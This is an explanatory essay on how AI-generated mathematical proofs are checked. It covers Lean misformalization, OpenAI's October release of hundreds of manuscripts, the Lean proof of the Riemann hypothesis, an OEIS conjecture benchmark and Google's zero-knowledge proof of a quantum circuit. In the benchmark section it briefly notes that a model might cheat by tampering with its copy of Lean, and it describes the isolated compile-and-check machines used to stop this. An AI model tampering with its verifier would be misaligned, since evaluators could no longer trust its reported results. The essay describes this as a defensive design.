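The vertical bar means "divides". The theorem looks almost identical to the correct one, but every number now counts as prime, so n itself can serve as the required prime (100 for n = 100, for example). The last line is a proof term, and the kernel checks its four parts in turn: the number n, and proofs that n ≤ n, that 1 divides n, and that n divides n. All four are correct. The proof uses no `sorry` and no extra axioms, and every independent checker would accept it.

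*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous writer Sonny, tests how well automatic checks catch such tricks. It presents seven tiny files that all compile. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another counts 1 as a prime. The list of axioms exposes two of the tricks, and rerunning the kernel exposes a third. The other three pass every automatic check, and only a person who reads the definitions will notice them.

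Some mistakes in a formal statement are less dangerous because they make it false, as in the version of Fermat's last theorem that allows 0. Lean will compile such a statement but reject any attempted proof of it. A successful proof is therefore some evidence that the formal statement is right, especially when almost any mistake would make it false.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, applies this reasoning to a much harder case. The AI company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose definitions alone take about 5,600 lines of AI-written Lean. Buzzard knew of nobody who had checked them all, and he thinks the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The argument wouldn't work for our false definition of a prime, because that mistake makes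 the theorem easier to prove.

The available counts do not give a reliable rate of misformalization. Buzzard reports that about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, or 13%, have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. But OpenAI had never said that it did, and some of the code correctly proves smaller results from the same papers, so this figure measures how much the formalizations cover. Eigner and colleagues mention a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mostly on other AIs to check the meaning of the translations. Reviewers found many incorrect statements in it. This finding does not give a rate either, but it suggests that AI reviewers are a poor substitute for people in this task.

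### What reviewers found in the ten results

The ten results had complete Lean proofs, so people mainly needed to check whether they proved the right theorems. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between the theorem in the Lean file, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement that the company advertises. The first two should mean the same thing, which a specialist can confirm by reading both. Whether they support the advertised achievement depends on earlier work and on how much the result matters.

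The audit covers 18 assessments of individual chapters, which the project had gathered by 27 August. No confirmed serious error remains in the main results of those chapters. The people who wrote the audit had organized the project and done some of the reviewing, so they were not independent judges of it. They warn readers not to count the 18 documents as 18 reviewers or 18 complete checks.

| Chapter and subject | Assessments | What still needed work |
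|---|---|---|
| 1. Sphere packing in high dimensions | 2 | Nobody rederived all the analytic estimates |
| 2. Error-correcting codes | 2 | Specialists should check some steps from representation theory |
| 3. Non-sofic groups | 2 | Conventions and parameters need careful matching |
| 4. Connes's rigidity conjecture | 1 | Few reviewers |
| 5. Cost of computing the permanent | 3 | Originality and credit |
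| 6. Quantum games | 1 | Reviewer withdrew an objection |
| 7. Closest vector problem | 2 | Some calculations are abbreviated |
| 8. Ehrhart's volume conjecture | 2 | Several analytic steps are too compressed to check |
| 9. Ramsey numbers | 1 | Few reviewers |
| 10. Extremal graph theory | 2 | One calculation is missing |

The objection to Chapter 6 came from a copying error. The chapter is about games in which two players who cannot communicate answer a referee's questions, possibly with the help of shared quantum particles. If they cannot win a single game with certainty, their chance of winning n copies played at once falls exponentially as n grows. One step of the proof uses the average probability that the players lose a further copy, given that they have won certain others. In the manuscript, W stands for winning and W with a bar over it stands for losing. The software that extracted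 text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned the formula into one about winning. In an early review, the reviewers objected to this step with an argument that made sense for the altered formula and could even have led to a counterexample to it. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

Yuen (2026) responded to the same chapter in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. He had proved a weaker version of the theorem in 2016, with a slower rate of decay. He presumed OpenAI's proof was correct, partly because of the Lean formalization, but did not yet understand why anyone would have tried this approach. He also complained that the manuscript explains routine material at length and then introduces its most important idea without comment in Section 4.

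Chapter 8 determines how large a convex shape can be if its centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, the answer is an area of 4½, which the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) attains. One reviewer asked for minor revisions to the chapter. The other asked for major ones, because the manuscript covers several limits and asymptotic estimates too briefly for a reader to verify them independently, but did not find a false step. The Lean file contains a complete proof of the formal theorem, so these gaps are in the written explanation. Readers can check whether the theorem is true by comparing the Lean statement with the published one, but to reuse the method they would have to work out the missing details themselves.

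Other mathematicians soon began building on the results, and their papers support those results to different degrees. Chapter 7, on the closest vector problem, has the best support. The problem is to find the point of a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions, nearest to a given target. OpenAI proved that it is hard even to find a lattice point within n^(1/400) times the smallest possible distance, where n measures the size of the problem. Zhao Song's later theorem raises the factor to n^(1/8 − ε), for any small positive ε. An algorithm that came within OpenAI's factor would also come within Song's larger one. So if Song's theorem is correct and uses the same definitions and assumptions, OpenAI's must be true.

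Under Connes's rigidity conjecture, a certain algebraic object determines the group used to build it, for groups of a particular kind. Zhou independently found two different groups with the same object, which is enough to refute the conjecture, though OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family of such groups. For Chapter 3, Fournier-Facio, and separately Kun and Thom, used OpenAI's method to construct new groups that finite permutations cannot approximate. This required them to understand the method, but they did not check every line of the chapter. Liu's paper related to Chapter 8 describes which shapes reach the maximum volume. Whether any shape can exceed that maximum is a separate question, so the paper doesn't check the disputed steps. Zhou and Liu both disclosed using AI, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so their work is independent of OpenAI's project but not of its models.

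The reviewers of Chapter 5 accepted the proofs but questioned how OpenAI described their originality. The chapter shows that certain kinds of calculation need many operations to compute the permanent, which resembles the determinant of a matrix but has no minus signs. Two of the main techniques were already well known. The reviewers thought OpenAI could fairly claim the constructions that make these techniques work for the permanent, but not a new general method. Lean cannot help with such disputes over credit because it does not compare a proof with the literature.

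### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a Lean certificate does not necessarily confirm the argument in the accompanying manuscript. In one example, a user wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The user argues that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are at least zero. Both claims are false. At x = 0, the product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, a chatbot returns a proof based on the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepts that proof, which establishes the theorem but not the user's argument for it.

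Bastounis and colleagues found similar changes in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In Lemma 8.6, the manuscript solves an equation by dividing each wave in a function's Fourier series by a number that may be very small. To control m derivatives of the solution, the manuscript uses m + 4 derivatives of the original function, but the closest Lean result uses m + 5. When the manuscript adds up the waves, the terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, where k is the frequency. The Lean proof uses a fourth power instead of a third, which requires one more derivative.

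The second mismatch is in an estimate for the effect of pressure, which OpenAI uses to prove that a solution is unique. The Lean version has a different bound on the right-hand side and proves it by a different argument. Neither version is clearly stronger.

These differences do not threaten the main theorem. The function in Lemma 8.6 is smooth, so it has as many derivatives as either version needs, and Lean accepted the full proof with the estimates it contains. Bastounis and colleagues show that nobody should cite the Lean files as proof of Lemma 8.6 with m + 4 derivatives, but they do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. A mathematician who wants to use that lemma elsewhere has to check the written argument. Lei and Ren rewrote and then simplified OpenAI's construction, and their work is better evidence that people can follow the main argument.

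Such mismatches arise easily because the AI revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel does not check the manuscript. If the written argument contains a mistake, the AI can succeed only by departing from it. Eigner and colleagues therefore distinguish a formal proof that preserves the statement from one that also preserves the argument. The first is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but an author who wants to know whether their own derivation is right needs the second.

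Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for all of mathematics. It matters less for any one theorem, because people can settle what a sentence means and compare it with a Lean statement, as Bastounis and colleagues did with Lemma 8.6.

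### The cost of the Fourier transform

Lean can also certify how many operations an algorithm needs. The discrete Fourier transform breaks a signal into waves. It takes n numbers x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ and computes n new ones,

yₖ = x₀ + x₁ωᵏ + x₂ω²ᵏ + … + xₙ₋₁ω⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᵏ,

where ω = e^(−2πi/n). Computing each of these sums separately takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, first separates the numbers in even positions from those in odd positions. It transforms each half and combines the results with n further operations. Repeating the split log₂ n times gives n log₂ n operations in all, or 24 for n = 8.

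On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that the fast Fourier transform (FFT) is not the best possible method in the standard linear-circuit model, where each operation computes au + bv from two earlier values u and v, with a and b fixed. About n√(log n) operations are enough for a transform of length n, and no linear circuit can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Maier, in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026), reports that the result has a machine-checked Lean proof.

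The Lean proof certifies both halves of OpenAI's theorem, for the definitions of "circuit" and "Fourier transform" in the file. The first half would be false if the definition of "circuit" put a fixed limit on the size of the multipliers a and b. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that, under such a limit, a linear circuit for this transform needs a number of operations at least proportional to n log n. A circuit with only about n√(log n) operations must therefore use multipliers that grow with n.

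The theorem does not cover speed on real hardware. The word "about" in its operation count leaves out a constant factor, which could be large. If the new circuits needed 10n√(log₂ n) operations, for example, they would use fewer than the usual method's n log₂ n only when n was larger than 2¹⁰⁰, far more numbers than any computer could store. The model also assumes exact arithmetic and does not count the work of moving data in and out of memory or finding the circuit. As with matrix multiplication, only timed comparisons could show that a program based on the new circuits is faster.

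### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released his Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November without a manuscript, so nobody had to check that the two matched. Torres observes that this left only the formal statement for people to check. Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, and mathematicians now applied them to Alpöge's: whether the formal statement has the right meaning, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

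The first question was unusually easy to answer, because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes that statement, so nobody could have written it to suit Alpöge's proof. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the function has well-known zeros. The Lean version also excludes s = 1. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean functions must return a value for every input, and the extra condition stops this arbitrary value from affecting the theorem.

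When Anthropic asked Buzzard in September to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's last theorem, his computer ran out of memory compiling it, and he had to borrow a 96-core machine from the company. He made no claims about the code until he had seen it compile. The Riemann proof was even longer. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled its 175,187 files without errors on the day it was released, as he records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also confirmed that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms.

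To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a challenge file that stated the theorem and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independently written tool confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

For the last question, Sutherland exported the whole proof as a data file of about 62 gigabytes. The export contains no programs, so malicious code hidden in the Lean files could not interfere with the checkers. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted the proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, Breitner's con-leche, accepted it in just over three minutes on 64 threads. The version of con-leche that came with Lean had returned no verdict because it did not support one of the definitions in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer one. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement, which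 also addresses the worry about Lean's logic.

The Lean and Mathlib communities announced on 21 November, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that they had certified both the statement and the proof as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but he put his files online with instructions for repeating them without it. Anyone can repeat the fastest check on a computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

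The code was still almost impossible to read. Alpöge had said that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, but *« C'était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that he apologized three days later and said the figure had been a joke. He also admitted that the code was full of rubbish. Neither admission affected the theorem, because none of the checks had relied on what he said about the proof.

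Volunteers then began to shorten the code and had removed about a fifth of it by 26 November. On 25 November, Anthropic released a much shorter edition of about 478,000 lines, which it had produced using Claude. Dehaye (2026) writes in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that this edition replaced the old one, but that more than 2,000 further changes over the next two days hardly shortened it. Dehaye, who used to work on the zeta function, had been looking for a shorter version himself but did not find the new one elegant.

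## OpenAI's release of hundreds of results

Dozens of people could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day because they had only one theorem to check. About six weeks earlier, OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts in a single evening, and mathematicians had to choose which ones to read first. The company had also said in September that it had many results, without saying what they were.

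### Unnamed results

Nobody could check the September announcement because it gave no details. The lack of detail also affected researchers who had no interest in checking OpenAI's claims. A student three years into a doctorate could not tell whether the company's model had already solved their problem. They could continue and risk coming second, or stop and risk abandoning a problem the model had never tried. Publishing a proof was also risky, since OpenAI might have an earlier manuscript.

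The dates on the manuscripts suggest that some people were in this position. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, picks out a proof that certain shallow quantum circuits can't tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The question went back to 1999, and Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes that many of his colleagues had been getting close to an answer. OpenAI's manuscript is dated 24 September, twelve days before they could read it. The wait was short, but nobody outside the company knew when it would end. OpenAI could have warned these researchers by publishing a list of the problems, without revealing any of the proofs.

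### The release of 6 October

OpenAI put the manuscripts in a public repository, sorted into 372 groups of related papers. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI credits the results to an unreleased model and says it consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish them. The company did not follow all of the group's advice, which included a request to stop testing advanced problems on closed models.

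The blog Proofs and Prompts collected mathematicians' first responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Xiaolei Wu received many messages containing the same PDF, which listed solutions to almost all the major open problems in group theory. Wu had tried many times to solve one of these problems with ChatGPT. Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI named no authors, did not submit the papers to journals, and had not explained how it chose the problems or how often it failed. He expected the checking to take months.

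Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) inventoried its contents in *On mass-produced math*. The table combines their figures with OpenAI's.

| Part of the release | Number |
|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 722 at first, 719 after three withdrawals |
| Groups of results | 372 |
| Groups that OpenAI counts as full solutions | 63%, or about 234 |
| Groups that solve special cases | 27%, or about 100 |
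| Groups whose result is a counterexample | 78 |
| Manuscripts with a Lean proof of the main result | 300 |
| Results with prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning | 10 |
| Problems that OpenAI gave the model | About 4,000 |

The remaining tenth of the groups, about 37, made some other kind of progress.

Many reports said that 42% of the work had a Lean proof. This was a share of manuscripts, not problems. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts, or 41.7%. Up to 81% of the 372 groups could have had a formalized result, if the 300 manuscripts all belonged to different groups. In November, Buzzard counted about 290 results with Lean code. He was probably counting groups, since his number is below 300 even though OpenAI had promised to keep adding formalizations. If so, about 78% of the groups had some Lean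 code by then.

The number of papers differs from the number of groups because many groups contain several papers. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) lists 73 papers in 40 groups for theoretical computer science and 50 papers in 37 groups for combinatorics. He also quotes a warning from OpenAI's repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

There is much less evidence about how the results were produced. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that a single AI agent had produced almost all the results from a single prompt. Outsiders can read the prompt and a summary of the attempts for ten results, but they have only the company's description for the other 362. Leech and colleagues object to calling the summaries "reasoning traces" because they leave out most of what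 the model did.

OpenAI also says that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. The most famous result is a 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. This result did not come from the standard procedure, so it may have cost far more than the average.

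### Proofs that nobody had read

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked for most of her career towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that if P ≠ NP, as nearly everyone assumes, then for a large class of optimization problems, no fast algorithm can guarantee even slightly better answers than a standard method already does. OpenAI's release included a proof of the conjecture with a Lean certificate.

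Moshkovitz tried to read the manuscript that night. She told Aaronson that nobody could read it without help from an AI, and that it cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied despite known obstacles. She asked OpenAI's Astra model for a clear statement of what one part of the construction achieved, and the model pieced it together from claims scattered through the paper. Aaronson was still "pretty sure" that the manuscript contained a proof, because of the Lean certificate. He said people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs in the release so far.

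On 10 October, however, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. They were less worried about the zeta function theorem. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, and an outside programmer had already repeated the Lean check.

### One wrong sign and three withdrawals

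On 7 October, less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a wrong sign had ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. One of the three dealt with a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is one of the Clay Institute's prize problems. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 other manuscripts. Leech and colleagues regard these withdrawals and repairs as normal for research at this level.

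The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. We can infer little from this about how many errors the release contained, because few people had read any of the papers closely by then. OpenAI deserves some credit for recording the withdrawals in a public history file, so that readers could see which papers had changed and why.

The episode also illustrates a risk of publishing hundreds of results together. When papers rely on each other, a mistake in one can undermine several. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. OpenAI's 62-page paper on the same question for solutions in fractions depends on two other new papers in the release, one about elliptic curves and one about modularity. A serious error in either would leave the main result without a proof. Four other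 papers cite the theorem on the zeta function, though their proofs may not all depend on it.

A mistake in the Unique Games proof would do less damage to related results. Moshkovitz noticed that OpenAI had also proved the conjecture's main applications directly, so those theorems would still hold. A reviewer with limited time would do best to start with the unformalized papers that many others rely on.

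### Was the success rate 9% or 45%?

Unlike in August, OpenAI said how many problems it had tried, so Wilton's complaint about failure rates was only partly fair. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group counts as one problem, the success rate is

372 / 4,000 = 9.3%.

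Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive", but point out that OpenAI gave a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. Both figures could be accurate.

The choice of problems could explain the whole difference. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI first tried 600 problems that suited the model and solved 45% of them (270), then tried 3,400 harder ones and solved 3% (102). The company could truthfully have reported a success rate of 45% after the first batch and 9.3% (372 of 4,000) after the second, with no change in the model. Outsiders would need the list of problems to rule out something similar.

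Repeated attempts could have the same effect. If a model has a 9.3% chance of solving each problem on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in six tries is

1 − (1 − 0.093)⁶ ≈ 44%.

In practice, repetition would help less than this, because a model that fails once has probably met a problem that is hard for it.

The rate also depends on the definition of success. If only full solutions count, the October rate falls to 234/4,000, or 5.9%. To reach 45% by loosening the definition, OpenAI would have had to count some progress on 1,800 problems. Including unchecked proofs that the model had rated as correct might bring the count closer to that. OpenAI may also have left out correct results that it considered too minor to publish, in which case 9.3% is too low.

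Comparisons between releases have the same weakness. In September the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten August results, a success rate of 2%. Even if the rumour is true, the two lists of problems may have been very different, so a rise from 2% to 9.3% would not show that the new model was almost five times better.

The computing time needed for a discovery also depends on how many problems were attempted. OpenAI's average of three hours is for each result, but the company tried nearly 11 problems for every result it published. If the failed attempts took just as long, it used about 32 hours of computing per published result. The larger figure is the better guide for someone planning to use the model on their own problem.

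None of this affects the truth of a theorem that Lean has checked. The proof about the zeta function would be just as valid if the model had failed on the other 3,999 problems. But the number of problems attempted does matter for a proof that nobody has checked properly. Models often write confident but wrong proofs, as First Proof's organizers found. Suppose OpenAI's model did so for 3,600 problems and the company's own review caught 99% of them. The remaining 36 would make up about a tenth of the release. A reader of an unformalized manuscript therefore has good reason to ask how many failures OpenAI had to filter out.

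### A test with a published list of problems

In *OEIS OPEN*, Adamczewski (2026) complains that companies announce solved problems without saying which problems they attempted. Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a test that avoids this omission. It uses 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of number sequences and known facts about them.

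Tsoukalas and colleagues had assembled the conjectures for AlphaProof Nexus, an earlier system that combines Google's Gemini models with a specialized prover. They started with 2,649 and asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting, suitable for automated proof and not famous. A Gemini agent then translated these into Lean. Adamczewski's test leaves out eight of them for technical reasons. Sequences suit a test like this because most of the conjectures involve only whole numbers and simple operations, which makes misformalization less likely.

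A model succeeds if it proves the conjecture or its negation in Lean. It can use a command line, a text editor and mathematical software, but not the internet. Since the model might cheat by tampering with its copy of Lean, only the text of its proof leaves the machine where it works. A second, clean machine compiles the proof, and a third checks it with SafeVerify, which does the same job as Comparator.

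Adamczewski ran three models once on every conjecture, with a limit of $50 for each. He also tested models with a limit of $200 on a random sample of 100 conjectures.

| System | Conjectures | Limit for each | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 | – | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | $50 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | $200 | 29% |
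| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | $200 | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | $200 | 44% |

The 9% figure for AlphaProof Nexus comes from Tsoukalas and colleagues, who reported 44 solutions but released only 38 of the proofs. They spent about $10 per solved conjecture, similar to Adamczewski's cost.

Because the list is fixed, readers can make comparisons that are impossible with OpenAI's two figures. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures using simple tools, while AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44 with a much more elaborate search. Success rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, and had not levelled off at $200. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more complex agent improved the success rate. With only 100 conjectures in the sample, the standard error is about five points, so the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 is not meaningful.

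Adamczewski acknowledges several weaknesses in the test. For 47% of the conjectures, the sequence's database entry lists no links or references, so probably few people had ever tried to prove them. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures. Some of the Lean statements are probably wrong, and wrong statements tend to be easier to settle, which would inflate every score. Adamczewski also ran Claude Opus 4.8's proofs through Comparator. It confirmed all but five of the accepted solutions, and the Lean statements for those five had an unusual defect. It also accepted two solutions that SafeVerify had run out of resources to judge. These changes lowered the score from 147 to 144.

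The best score, 44%, is close to OpenAI's 45% only by coincidence. Tsoukalas and colleagues deliberately left out famous problems, while OpenAI's results included 90 from an AI-made ranking of the 500 most important problems in mathematics. OEIS Open measures how often a model settles obscure conjectures about sequences at a given price. We have no comparable figure for OpenAI's unreleased model, and could get one only if the company ran it on this list or somebody else's.

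### Dividing up the work

Mathematicians organized much of the checking themselves. On 24 October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited everyone from students to professors to help improve OpenAI's manuscripts, which they said could be hard to understand or lack citations. They also asked for volunteer reviewers and which of OpenAI's subject categories each could cover. OpenAI promised to pay for workshops and conferences about major results produced by AI.

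People made quick progress on some of the famous results, including OpenAI's proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. These are hypothetical zeros, very close to 1, of certain L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Andrew Granville, a number theorist in Montreal, had spent decades trying to rule them out. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 5 November that mathematicians had been posting simpler and simpler proofs. Ben Green of the University of Oxford found an elegant version in conversation with Astra and claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages while trying to use more elementary tools.

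Green and others relied on AI models, but this matters little for a three-page proof that many number theorists can check themselves. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another of the new proofs, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. A mathematician who works this way ends up with a proof he understands, but may never learn whether OpenAI's original manuscript contains a mistake.

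Later work has confirmed other results from the release. In November, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which immediately implies OpenAI's October theorem on the zeta function. Pass's proof supports the bound for matrix multiplication.

These results attracted attention because many people already cared about them. Checking the less famous ones depends more on Lean, but as of 8 October, 419 of the 719 manuscripts had no Lean proof of their main result. Before relying on one of those 419, a mathematician should check whether OpenAI has since added a formal proof or a specialist has worked through the written one.

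## Google's zero-knowledge proof of a quantum circuit

In March 2026 Google announced that a future quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much internet traffic, with far fewer resources than anyone had shown before. Google kept the new method secret, whereas mathematicians had OpenAI's October manuscripts, although these were hard to read. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) supported Google's claim with a zero-knowledge proof that they had the main part of the attack, a quantum circuit of a stated size.

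A person, not an AI, found the method. Craig Gidney, who works at Google Quantum AI (a quantum-computing group, despite its name), writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he found the improvement himself around mid-2025, and he mentions no help from AI. The case matters here because a company whose AI found an algorithm could use the same zero-knowledge technique to prove that it has the algorithm.

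### Commitments

A commitment is the simplest way to put a hidden result on record. In the comments on Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, readers recalled that scientists once used anagrams for this. In 1610 Galileo sent Johannes Kepler an anagram of a Latin sentence saying that Saturn was made of three bodies. Kepler rearranged the letters into a sentence about two moons of Mars. An anagram is therefore a poor commitment, because it can fit more than one text. Galileo's claim was also wrong, since he had seen Saturn's rings, and committing to it in advance was no evidence that it was correct.

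A modern hash function such as SHA-256 solves the first problem. It turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same number. If a company publishes the hash in a place with a reliable date, it can also show later that it had the text by that date. The second problem remains because a hash doesn't show that the text is correct.

Outsiders can sometimes guess a short text from its hash. If a company hashed only the name of a broken cipher, they could hash the names of all the ciphers in use and look for a match. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing prevents this. A company could also publish one hash of an argument for a conjecture and another of an argument against it, then reveal only the argument that turned out to be right, so readers need to know how many commitments it has made.

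### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders check a claim about the hidden text before anyone reveals it. Suppose Anna has coloured a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries always differ. Many maps can't be coloured this way, and it can be very hard to tell whether a large one can. Anna wants to convince Ben that she has a colouring without showing it to him.

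1. Anna swaps the three colours around at random, for example by turning red into blue, blue into green and green into red. She then gives Ben a separate commitment to each country's new colour.
2. Ben picks any two neighbouring countries.
3. Anna opens the commitments for those two countries only, and Ben checks that they have different colours.
4. They repeat this many times, and Anna makes a new random swap each time.

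A zero-knowledge proof must have three properties, and we can check each of them here.

- Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the checker. If Anna has a valid colouring, every pair of neighbours that Ben picks will have different colours.
- Soundness means that a cheat almost always fails. If the map has 100 borders and Anna has no valid colouring, at least one border is bad, so Ben catches her with a probability of at least 1/100 in each round. After 1,400 rounds, her chance of escaping is less than one in a million.
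- Zero knowledge means that the checker learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. In each round Ben sees two different colours chosen at random, which he could have made up himself. He can't combine rounds to work out the colouring, because the colours change every time.

Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* that any proof people can verify, not just one about maps, has a zero-knowledge version. One way to get it is to translate the task of checking the proof into a colouring problem.

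Anna can also do without Ben by hashing her commitments and using the result to decide which borders to open, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. She can then publish the whole exchange as one file for anyone to check. But she can also retry in private until the hash gives borders that suit her. A one-in-a-million chance of cheating successfully is therefore too high for a published proof, and cryptographers often aim for about one in 2¹²⁸.

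### What Google's program checks

Elliptic-curve cryptography is based on a rule for adding two points on a curve to get a third. Bitcoin and Ethereum use a curve called secp256k1, with the equation y² = x³ + 7, where x and y are whole numbers and the arithmetic wraps around at a 256-bit prime. A user's private key is a number k, and the public key is the sum of k copies of a fixed starting point. No ordinary computer can recover k from the public key in a reasonable time, but a large quantum computer could, using an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994.

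Nearly all the work in this attack goes into adding points. Researchers measure the resources the attack needs by counting logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli gates, which flip one bit if two others are both 1. Toffoli gates are hard to run on a quantum computer, and their number largely determines how long the attack takes.

Babbush and colleagues claimed to have two circuits that add points on secp256k1, one using at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other using at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. Each circuit has at most 17 million operations in total and gives the correct answer on 9,024 test inputs.

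To prove these claims, Google wrote a public checking program that takes a secret circuit as its input. The program does four things.

1. It computes the circuit's SHA-256 hash and publishes it along with the limits on qubits and gates.
2. It generates 9,024 pairs of points to add, using the circuit's own bytes as the starting value for a random-number generator.
3. It simulates the circuit on each pair and counts the gates.
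4. It stops with an error if any answer is wrong or the circuit exceeds a limit.

An ordinary computer usually cannot simulate a quantum circuit with over a thousand qubits, but it can simulate this one because the circuit adds two points, which is an ordinary calculation. A quantum computer would run the circuit on a huge number of inputs at once, but the checking program can simulate it on one input at a time.

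Google then had to prove that the program had run to the end without revealing the circuit. It used SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine that proves what a program produced from hidden inputs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers and publishes the total. If the total is 5, a reader can be sure the program added two numbers to get 5, but can't tell whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

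SP1 works like a simple processor that records its state after every step. Each state follows from the one before by a fixed rule, so the run becomes a long list of equations. SP1 proves these in blocks of about four million instructions and combines the results. A last step, called Groth16, compresses everything into a short proof and makes it zero-knowledge.

In the comments on Aaronson's post, Danylo Yakymenko objected that nobody could know whether the published hash belonged to a circuit like the one Google described. Gidney replied that the proof covers this, because the program that tests the circuit also computes the circuit's hash. Yakymenko accepted the answer and pointed out that the proof would work without a published hash. The hash still serves as a commitment, so if Google ever releases the circuits, readers can confirm that they are the ones it tested.

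### From one addition to the whole attack

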